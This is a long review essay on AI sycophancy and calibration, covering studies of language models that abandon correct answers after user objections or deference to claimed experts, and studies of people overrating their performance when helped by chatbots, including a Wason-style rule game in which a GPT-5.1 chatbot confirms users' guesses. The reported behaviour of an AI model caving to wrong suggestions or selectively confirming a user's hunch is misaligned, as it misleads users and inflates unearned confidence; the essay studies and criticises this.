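Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds that the model is right fall from 4 to about 1.7, so its confidence should fall to 63% and it should keep its answer. With two options, the ideal observer switches only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as the ideal observer. Its reaction to agreeing advice was about right (1.1 times the ideal). In the example, a drop 2.58 times as large would take confidence from 80% to 37%, and the model would switch answers. The next table shows how confident Gemma had to be to keep its answer more than half the time.

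| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which the ideal observer keeps its answer | Confidence at which Gemma usually kept its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 50% | above 77% |
| 60% | above 60% | above 92% |
| 70% | above 70% | above 96% |

The ideal observer may be the wrong standard here, because it assumes that the adviser and the model make independent errors. The researchers told Gemma that the adviser had learned from exactly the same data, which suggests that the two would share many mistakes. If so, disagreement from a more accurate adviser is stronger evidence that the model is wrong than the formula implies. That might justify some of the extra weight Gemma gave to opposing advice, but it doesn't justify the first row of the table, where the advice was no more informative than a coin toss and Gemma still tended to follow it unless its confidence in its own answer was quite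 high.

In an ordinary chat, the model's earlier answers stay in its context, so both biases affect its confidence, in opposite directions. When Gemma's earlier answer was in its context and the advice opposed that answer, its final confidence averaged only about 9 points above the ideal. The radiologists who underweighted an AI and also counted its evidence twice similarly made errors that offset each other.

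GPT-4o showed both biases too, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also tended to keep answers it could see. These models are now old, and the advice came from another model rather than a user. The main results measure how much Gemma shifted in response to advice, not how often its final answers were correct.

### When a user objects

In 2023, Laban and colleagues found that asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). That figure combines good and bad changes, which *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measures separately. Under several kinds of objection, a Qwen model and a Llama model changed about 42% of their right answers to wrong ones, but only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers to right ones.

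Lee got much better results from small models by allowing them longer replies in which to reason. The questions came from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, and the objection was always "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee limited the length of the model's reply in tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded its final answer.

| Model | Reply limit | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
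|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

The longer limit did little to prevent caving but greatly increased corrections. Each question had four options, so a model that always switched at random would correct a third of its mistakes. The Qwen models corrected more than that while keeping most of their right answers, so they must have been doing more than guessing.

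Letting a model think probably helps less when the answer has to be recalled rather than worked out. A model that never learned someone's date of birth can't find it by thinking harder. *Not One Belief* (2026), which used conversational questions with short factual answers, found that empty challenges made models abandon right answers but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones.

### Newer models

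*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often newer models adopt an answer that a user suggests. On half of the questions, the model had been right and the suggestion was wrong, and on the other half the reverse was true. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%.

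Opus 5 looks far better than Sonnet 5 when only caving is counted, but it also accepted at most 54% of the correct suggestions. That upper limit assumes that every trustworthy suggestion it adopted was correct, and it follows from correct suggestions making up half of the total. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of the suggestions, both correct and wrong.

Models seem mostly to treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight, though the word "sycophancy" suggests that they give way to please the user. To test whether pleasing the user was the cause, Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The models followed the user's wrong belief about as often as they did without being told this. When a user and a more trustworthy source each backed a different wrong answer, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

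In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on short moral dilemmas. They measured how often each model changed its verdict after an objection, then subtracted how often it did so when asked again without one. The table shows this difference, in percentage points, for four of the models.

| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
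|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across the models, how much one kind of objection changed a model's answers barely predicted how much the other kind would. A company that tested chatbots only by asking "are you sure?" might choose GPT-5 mini for its firmness.

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite view and 65 when the user mildly disputed the answer. It did this largely by redoing the calculation. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite view. A test that counted only changed answers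 would count Sonnet 4.6's corrections as caving.

### Users who say they are experts

Models seem to give in to experts more often than to laypeople, at least in medicine. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the odds of sycophancy in a longer conversation were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople. At that ratio, a model that gave in to 5% of laypeople's objections would give in to about 12% of physicians'. Models gave in 1.8% to 5.5% of the time on most kinds of medical question, but 16.6% of the time on questions about epidemiology and risk factors.

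*ROUNDS* (2026) found a much larger effect when it gave seven models misleading advice about a diagnosis. On one set of cases, average final accuracy was 61.0% when the advice appeared to come from a layperson and 34.1% when it appeared to come from a clinician. Models built for medicine were more susceptible than general ones. On a set of medical exam questions, the four medical models' accuracy fell 20 to 38 points more when the advice was framed as a clinician's than when it was framed as a layperson's, compared with 5 to 15 points more for the three general models.

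The effect may not hold everywhere. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which users' opinions overrode the models' learned knowledge whether or not the users claimed expertise.

It's reasonable to give a doctor's opinion more weight than a layperson's, because doctors are more often right about medicine. A test in which the expert is always wrong shows only the harm of deferring, as do the studies in which researchers planted errors in advice to doctors. But doctors most need a second opinion when their own diagnosis is wrong. A model that defers because the user is a doctor is least useful then, and the doctor may take its agreement as confirmation.

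### What training contributes

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it on example replies. Many then train it further on people's choices between pairs of replies. Researchers often blame this last stage, called preference training, for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer a well-written reply that agrees with them to a correct one.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy. One measures how often a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one after up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. The other two measure agreement with opinions and excessive validation.

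After fine-tuning on example replies, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On the rebuttal test, the models gave in 59% to 78% of the time before any fine-tuning and 43% to 68% of the time at the end of training.

People's preferences could still be part of the cause. Larger models wrote many of the example replies, and those models had probably been through preference training themselves, so the examples could have passed on the preference for agreement. But a model could also give way without any such preference, because it has to use what is in the conversation, such as a document or a correction, and a user's mistaken claim is in the conversation too.

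Training could also make a model overconfident. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive no reward, the model loses nothing by guessing, like the participants in the film experiments who had no money at stake. There is some evidence that training makes models' stated confidence less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* finds that fine-tuning models to follow instructions worsens their calibration.

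Asking a model how sure it is may not help much either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) concludes that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities it assigns to its answers are a better guide to whether it is right, but chatbot users normally don't see them.

### What developers ask of their models

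*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote and uses in training, asks Claude to avoid sycophancy, but also to acknowledge uncertainty and express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty" among the rules in the February 2025 version. The Decoder quotes OpenAI as wanting its models to behave like "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise."

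The hard part of following these rules is knowing when an objection is a good one. In one of Lee's tests, telling a small Qwen model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect. Training on a rule may work better than stating it in a prompt, but developers have to measure whether it does. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built for this purpose.

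### Less caving without more stubbornness

Many remedies for caving make models less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. Lee adjusted a Qwen model's internal activity to make it keep its answers, and caving fell from 6.1% to zero. Corrections also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change. Shapira and colleagues found that prompts warning models against sycophancy toward users also made them less likely to accept answers from trustworthy sources.

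*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared six remedies for conformity on 23 open models. Each model faced a group of other models that all gave the same answer, so the results may not apply exactly to pressure from users. Five of the remedies asked for an immediate answer, and each of these helped models keep right answers only by making them accept fewer corrections. The best previously published remedy of the five, which asked models to reflect, raised the share of right answers kept on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered the share of wrong answers corrected by 15.3 points.

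The sixth remedy asked the model to work through the question step by step before answering. On MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer, the share of right answers they kept rose by 7.2 points and the share of corrections they accepted rose by 9.6 points. On very hard science questions and factual recall, the usual trade-off between the two remained. This fits the pattern in Lee's results and *Not One Belief* that a model needs some way to check its answer before it can tell a good objection from a bad one.

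Training can also sometimes make a model better at both resisting unsupported objections and accepting real evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to do one or both. Training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist reduced its caving on a fact-checking dataset by 33 points, but also made it about 50 points less likely to correct itself when given evidence. Training it to do both reduced caving and increased corrections on three of four datasets. The same training made Qwen3-8B cave more on three of the four, perhaps because it had seldom caved before.

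Researchers disagree about how closely the two behaviors are linked inside a model. Ma and colleagues found that caving and accepting evidence depend on many of the same internal components, and Shapira and colleagues found a similar overlap. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar, 2026) found that either deference to a source or agreement with users can be reduced with a much smaller effect on the other. If that is right, a model trained to resist pressure from users could still accept a wrong answer labelled as coming from a verified source. Such a label led seven of the eight models Kumar tested to abandon 45% to 88% of their right answers.

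A user can also make a good objection easier for a model to recognize by supplying evidence. Before any extra training, the models in Ma and colleagues' study corrected an average of 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when the user gave them a reference note with relevant evidence. They corrected 40% to 56% when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, beginning with "I think".

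## Test takers who improve with AI and overrate themselves

Users can only object to a chatbot's mistake if they suspect one, and people who think they are doing well have less reason to look. In the film experiments, people became more confident while their accuracy fell. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) examines a situation that is probably more common, in which AI improves people's scores but they still greatly overestimate how well they did. *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the work as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026).

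In the first of two studies, 246 Americans answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the LSAT using ChatGPT (GPT-4o). They had to send it at least one message per problem and could copy the problem into the chat with a button. They rated their confidence after each answer, and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had answered correctly. The study had no group without AI, so the researchers compared the scores with those of 3,543 people who had answered the same problems unaided for a 2021 study by Jansen and colleagues.

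People using ChatGPT solved 12.98 problems on average, compared with 9.45 in the earlier sample, but thought they had solved 16.50. The gain and the overestimate were both about 3.5 points, though Fernandes and colleagues describe them as three and four.

ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so people using it did slightly worse on average than if they had copied every answer. About 55% of them beat ChatGPT's average, but a score of 14 was enough for that, and nobody scored above 16. Many added little of their own. About three quarters of users' messages were copies or near copies of the problem, and 59% of users described using ChatGPT in ways the researchers classed as highly trusting.

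### Did AI make the overrating worse?

The first study shows that people overrate themselves while using AI. Testing whether AI makes people overrate themselves more requires a comparison with similar people who worked without it. The title of HIIT's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, encourages readers to assume that AI has this effect. HIIT is a Finnish research institute.

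In the second study, 207 people worked alone and 245 used ChatGPT. The researchers promised everyone a 50-pence bonus if their estimate closely matched their score, so that they would try to judge themselves accurately.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 9.71 | 13.31 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 13.62 | 17.13 |
| Overestimate | 3.91 | 3.82 |
| Average confidence when right | 77.6 | 86.0 |
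| Average confidence when wrong | 73.0 | 82.6 |

People without AI overrated themselves just as much. AI raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so the study supports the first claim but not the second.

Other measures give different results. People with AI estimated that they had made 2.9 mistakes but had made 6.7, so their estimate was 43% of the actual number, compared with 62% for people without AI. AI looks harmful by that measure, but it looks helpful by the confidence ratings, which imply an overconfidence gap of roughly 18 points with AI and 27 without. Metacognitive sensitivity was almost the same in both groups (0.62 with AI and 0.61 without), and not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

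The idea that AI worsens overrating may come from the first study, in which a statistical model estimated participants' bias at about twice that of the 2021 sample. That difference disappeared once the researchers collected their own comparison group. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, still illustrates the first study with a diagram in which the gap widens.

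The second study isn't a perfect test either. Fernandes and colleagues don't say whether they split the sample into two groups at random. They also excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only five of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. The study could have missed a modest effect of AI in either direction.

The bonus doesn't seem to have helped. People with AI overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems in the second study, which offered the bonus, and by 3.5 in the first, which didn't. But the bonus was only 50 pence, and the second study had no group without it.

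### The weakest performers

People who do badly on a test usually overrate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the effect disappeared among people using AI. Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that low and high performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts.

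The raw scores don't support this. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group solved 10.8 problems and claimed 15.3, overrating themselves by about 4.5, while the highest-scoring group solved 16 and claimed 17.7, overrating themselves by 1.7. In the second study, the lowest scorers again overrated themselves more than the highest scorers did, though the difference was smaller with AI than without.

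The claim that the effect disappeared rests on the statistical model. It gives each person a level of skill on an unlimited scale, and uses a standard S-shaped curve, Φ, to convert that into a share of right answers:

actual share right = Φ(skill)

believed share right = Φ((skill + b) / σ)

Here b is a general tendency to overrate oneself, and σ reflects how little people know about their own skill. When σ is 1, everyone overestimates their skill by the same amount. When it is above 1, people's estimates bunch toward the middle, so weak performers overrate themselves more and strong ones less. In the second study, σ was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with AI, and the researchers couldn't distinguish 1.13 from 1.

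The next table shows what the model's estimates from the second study imply for people with three different scores.

| Actual score | Believed score without AI | Believed score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 63% | 63% |
| 60% | 74% | 78% |
| 80% | 85% | 90% |

In the model, the effect fades because better performers overrate themselves more with AI. Weak performers judge themselves no more accurately with AI than without it. Average overrating can still be the same in both groups, because people with AI scored higher and overrating is smaller at higher scores.

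A low score is also harder to interpret when everyone has the same chatbot, because a low scorer may have been a poor reasoner or may have overridden ChatGPT at the wrong moments. Scores were more tightly bunched with AI, and Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but left them unaware of how well they were doing.

### People who say they know about AI

After the test, the people who had used AI filled in a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI. Those who reported more technical understanding were more confident and overestimated their scores more, but they didn't solve more problems. The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was about 0.2 in both studies, so technical understanding accounts for only about 4% of the differences in how much people overestimated their scores.

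The questionnaire measures what people think they know, so someone who rates themselves highly on everything would report a good understanding of AI and also claim a high test score, even if neither caused the other. The researchers could have checked this by giving the questionnaire to the people who took the test without AI, but they didn't. The finding is still a reason not to assume that confident AI users are careful.

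### Does a fluent answer feel like understanding?

The usual explanation for why people overrate themselves when using AI is that they take the chatbot's fluency as a sign of their own understanding. Someone who has followed a clear explanation may feel they could have solved the problem themselves. Dolan relates this to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something more deeply than they do.

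If this is right, people who see more of an AI's reasoning should rate their own performance higher. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 559 people ten LSAT problems and an AI assistant. One group saw only the AI's answers. A second also saw a summary of its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. A third saw the full trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer.

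| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting the AI was (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Seeing the AI's reasoning made people trust it more and enjoy using it more, but barely changed how they rated their own performance. The full-trace group overestimated their performance more because they solved fewer problems. They also used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning. The researchers chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten, but one model may still have written more clearly than the other. The other two groups are easier to compare because both used GPT-5, and their scores and overestimates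 didn't differ significantly.

People who saw no reasoning still overestimated their scores by 17% of the test, close to the 19% in the second ChatGPT study. This is evidence against the simplest version of the fluency explanation.

The researchers think fluency leads people to overestimate their scores by making the AI more enjoyable, because people who found the AI more interesting and exciting also overestimated more. But they estimate that this effect is only about a seventh of a problem out of ten. People also estimated their scores before they rated the AI, so thinking they had done well may have made them enjoy it more.

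A different explanation is that people overrate the AI. In the first ChatGPT study, people thought on average that ChatGPT alone would solve 17.7 of the 20 problems, but it solved 13.65. Some people must have entered impossible estimates above 20, but two of the four score groups show no sign of this, and their averages were 17.7 and 18.0. Someone who copies most of ChatGPT's answers and thinks it gets nearly 18 right can reasonably expect to score 16 or 17, so their error comes more from misjudging ChatGPT than from misjudging themselves.

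In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which Koch describes, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right. This fits the idea that people mainly misjudge the AI. If so, telling them how often it solves problems of this kind might help more than asking them to reflect on their own understanding. Neither set of LSAT experiments tested this.

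Unlike the people in the earlier studies, all three groups in *Explaining Too Much?* outscored the models, which solved five problems alone. But the researchers deliberately included problems that the models got wrong, which gave people more errors to catch. A model may also have failed a problem by chance during selection, then solved it when a participant asked.

People in the experiment who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more carefully when working with AI also overestimated their scores slightly more. As with the questionnaire about AI knowledge, this may only show that some people rate themselves highly on everything.

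### Advice that raises confidence in both the AI and oneself

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) gives better evidence that AI advice can raise self-confidence. Participants listed the steps for organizing events such as a dinner party or a camping trip, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each plan. In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see advice that the researchers had generated with GPT-4. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see advice or not, and those who saw it became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

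People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, so some of them had reason to feel more confident about the result. The question about their own confidence, "How confident were you in planning this event?", could also refer to the plan they had just made with help. But the researchers had removed a key step from each piece of advice, and people who relied on it tended to miss important information because they didn't check the advice thoroughly, so at least some of their extra confidence was probably unearned.

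Confidence could then lead to heavier use. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) argues that people who feel confident and reassured ask narrower questions and leave more of the work, including checking, to the AI. Those choices shape the rest of the exchange and can reinforce people's reliance on the AI.

Whether this happens depends on whether people are confident in the AI or in themselves. In the first event-planning experiment, people asked for advice more when they were confident in the AI, but less when they were confident in themselves. Advice that raises both kinds of confidence therefore has opposing effects on later use. Koch also cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little. Their overconfidence would lead them to override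 more advice, including correct advice.

These experiments measured confidence and use within a single session, so none of them observed the full loop. In an experiment Koch describes, Li and colleagues found that people's self-confidence moved toward the confidence an AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was gone. This shows that the effect can last, but not that it grows or leads people to use AI more.

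In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues that lasted an academic term, high-school students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than others in math practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it, and didn't recognize that their performance had suffered. The experiment doesn't show that misplaced confidence made students use the tutor more. To find out, researchers would need to measure the same people's confidence and AI use repeatedly. A three-wave study like *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) is better suited to this than a single session.

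### Feedback on how people use the AI

As a remedy, *Explaining Too Much?* recommends having people reason for themselves before they see the AI's answer. The button in the full-trace group was partly meant to encourage this, but that group solved the fewest problems. The group also used a different model, so the result doesn't rule the remedy out.

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tried giving people feedback on their use of AI. In August 2026, 704 people in the UK practiced ten fraction problems, seeing the correct answer after each. Most could use a chatbot during practice, which gave guidance by default and full solutions only on request. All participants then took a six-question test without AI.

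After each practice problem, some people received a short message describing how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their learning and what to notice about their understanding. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for. A third group got both the messages and this scoring.

| | Practice problems on which people requested the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
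|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Chatbot only | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot and reward | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

Feedback cut the odds that someone would request a full answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). It also raised test scores by about 5 percentage points, or a third of a question. The feedback may well work, but the evidence is weak. Both effects only just reached significance, and only because the researchers had registered one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction.

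The feedback didn't detectably improve how well people predicted their test scores or how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They may have asked for fewer answers because the messages made them self-conscious about it, without learning anything about how well they understood fractions. About as many of them requested at least one full answer as in the chatbot-only group, but people who had just requested one were less likely to do so again on the next problem if they received feedback (56% of the time, compared with 70% without it).

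The reward made people use the chatbot less overall, but it had no significant effect on requests for full answers or on test scores. Access to the chatbot alone didn't significantly lower test scores, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They suggest this is because people had to ask explicitly for a full answer, and fewer than 40% of the chatbot-only group ever did.

On average, people in this experiment underestimated how well they would do on the test, so working with AI doesn't always make people overrate themselves. Fractions may make people less sure of themselves than logic problems do, and these people were predicting their performance on a test they would take alone. They had also seen the correct answer after every practice problem, which the LSAT test takers had not. Maier and colleagues showed the answers to everyone, so they couldn't measure how much this helped.

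## A chatbot that confirms the user's hypothesis

Unlike the people practicing fractions, who saw the right answer after every problem, someone exploring a hunch with a chatbot usually has only the chatbot's examples and arguments to go by. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that if the chatbot picks examples to fit the hunch, the person will grow surer of it without getting any closer to the truth. This would happen even to someone who reasoned perfectly from the examples and had no wish for the hunch to be right.

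### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. In Wason's version, participants learned that the sequence 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and tried to discover the rule by proposing other sequences. An experimenter answered yes or no to each one, and participants could announce the rule whenever they felt sure. Many people first think of a rule like "even numbers going up by two" and try 8-10-12 or 20-22-24. The answer is yes every time, because the rule is any three numbers in increasing order. People who test only sequences that fit their guess never learn that 1-2-50 fits too.

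Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Failing to Falsify* that only six of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 eventually found it. On average, the six had tried about 18 sequences that contradicted their current guess for every ten that fit it. The other 23 had tried only two or three for every ten.

Testing examples that fit a guess often works well. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, explain that it fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, and that Wason designed his puzzle to produce such guesses. For example, someone who wrongly thinks every bus on a road goes to the station will soon discover the mistake by taking those buses. But someone who thinks only the number 12 goes there, and so takes only the 12, will never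 learn that other buses go there too.

Wason's participants chose their own tests. In Batista and Griffiths' version, people state a guess and the chatbot chooses the next example.

### How confirming examples raise confidence

Suppose a user has a hypothesis, h\*, and tells a chatbot about it. If the chatbot ignored h\* and drew its examples from the world, the user's belief would eventually settle on whichever hypothesis matched the world best. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws an example d from p(d|h\*), the distribution of examples that would be expected if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this, treats the example as independent evidence, and compares h\* with a rival hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

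new odds on h\* = old odds × p(d|h\*) / p(d|h)

On average this raises the odds on h\*, whether or not h\* is true, because the example came from h\*.

Suppose a user considers two rules equally likely. The true rule is broad, and the other allows only a fifth of the sequences it does. For example, "even numbers in increasing order" is roughly this narrow compared with "even numbers", since three different numbers can appear in six orders. Any sequence that fits both rules is five times as probable under the narrow rule, because the broad rule spreads its probability over five times as many sequences. Each confirming sequence therefore multiplies the odds on the narrow rule by 5.

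| Confirming sequences seen | Odds on the narrow rule | Probability of the narrow rule | Chance of seeing only these if the sequences came from the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 20% |
| 2 | 25 to 1 | 96% | 4% |
| 3 | 125 to 1 | 99% | 0.8% |

A sequence drawn from the true rule would refute the narrow one 80% of the time. The sycophantic chatbot never shows such a sequence to a user who has guessed the narrow rule.

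The user's arithmetic is correct, but it rests on a false belief about where the sequences come from. A user who knew the chatbot was choosing sequences to fit the guess would expect the same ones whichever rule was true. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the odds would stay even however many sequences the chatbot produced.

### Why the average belief doesn't move

Now suppose 100 users each consider the two rules equally likely, and 50 state the narrow rule while 50 state the broad one. Those who state the narrow rule see a sequence that fits it, and their belief in it rises to 83%. Those who state the broad rule see a sequence drawn from the broad rule. For ten of them, the sequence also fits the narrow rule, so their belief in the narrow rule rises to 83%. The other 40 see a sequence that rules out the narrow rule.

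| | Users at 83% on the narrow rule | Users who have ruled it out | Average belief in the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot draws from each user's guess | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Chatbot draws from the true rule | 20 | 80 | 17% |

With the sycophantic chatbot, every user has become surer of something, but the average belief is exactly where it began.

The same holds for any number of rules. After some initial evidence d₀, such as the sequence 2-4-6, a user believes each rule h with probability p(h|d₀) and states one of them, h\*, with that probability. The chance that the chatbot then shows a particular example d is:

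p(d) = sum over all rules h\* of p(d|h\*) × p(h\*|d₀)

By Bayes' rule, the user's new belief in any rule h is:

p(h|d₀, d) = p(d|h) × p(h|d₀) / p(d)

The denominator is the same sum, p(d). The average new belief is the second expression multiplied by p(d) and added up over every possible example, so p(d) cancels. The probabilities p(d|h) add up to 1, which leaves p(h|d₀), the belief the user started with. The true rule doesn't appear in the calculation, so the average can't move toward it.

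This assumes that users state each rule in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If a very slight preference for the narrow rule led all 100 users to state it, they would all see a confirming sequence, and the average belief in the wrong rule would rise from about 50% to 83%. When most people share the same mistaken hunch, a sycophantic chatbot could increase the average belief in it.

### Three rounds with a chatbot

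Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online to play a rule-discovery game with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Everyone saw 2-4-6 in the first round and a new sequence from the chatbot in each of the next two. In every round, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right.

The chatbot had five versions, each with different hidden instructions. If a user guessed "increases by two", the confirming version might offer 8-10-12 and the contradicting version 2-8-14. Both sequences fit the true rule. A third version used random even numbers from a list prepared in advance, a fourth praised the user enthusiastically, and the fifth was ordinary GPT-5.1, instructed only to run the game.

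| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradicts the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praises the user | 11.8% | – |
| Confirms the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

(The paper shows the missing figure only on a chart.)

People with the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, but they ended the game more confident than they started. Their results were much like those of people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses.

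The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The researchers predicted that fewer people would find the rule with the confirming chatbot than with the contradicting one. Fewer did (8.4% versus 14.1%), but the difference could be due to chance. People also found the rule less often with the ordinary chatbot than with the contradicting one, but that difference was significant only on a one-sided test. The large gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random sequences is very unlikely to be due to chance, although that comparison was exploratory.

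Batista and Griffiths also report that the ordinary and confirming chatbots were statistically equivalent. This means only that the two discovery rates probably differ by less than 11.9 percentage points. That margin is wide for rates below 10%, and it is larger than the 8-point gap between the ordinary and contradicting chatbots.

People given random sequences also dropped out more often. About 16% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those with the confirming chatbot. If 16% also gave no final guess and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate with random sequences would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the ordinary chatbot's rate.

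Random sequences probably did better than deliberate contradiction because they ruled out more patterns at once. After seeing 2-8-14, someone who had guessed "increases by two" can switch to "increases by the same amount each time" and still be wrong. A sequence like 40-6-18 (an invented example) fits far fewer patterns.

Being right didn't make people feel sure, either. With the contradicting chatbot, confidence fell by 20.6 points overall but by only 15.8 among those who failed to find the rule, so the few who found it must have lost about 50 points. They had given up a wrong guess they believed in, and after two surprises in a row it was reasonable for them to doubt the new one.

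### Do users take the examples at face value?

The theory assumes that users don't realize the chatbot is choosing examples to suit them, or don't allow for it. People can allow for how examples were chosen when someone tells them. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, told 184 people that three kinds of animal, such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels, shared a property, and asked how likely it was that all mammals had it. Some participants believed that a helpful person had picked the animals to show how varied the creatures with the property were. Others believed that a student had found them by opening a book at random. The first group was more reluctant to generalize from three similar animals, presumably because a helpful person would have picked more varied ones if they could.

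Without such an explanation, many people don't make the correction. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) found that a substantial share of participants considered only the information in front of them and ignored how it had been selected. In an earlier version of the paper, Enke reports that some people corrected fully for the selection, while many didn't correct at all.

Users may not suspect that a sycophantic chatbot is selecting what it tells them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people discuss political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Participants considered the first kind unbiased and the second highly biased.

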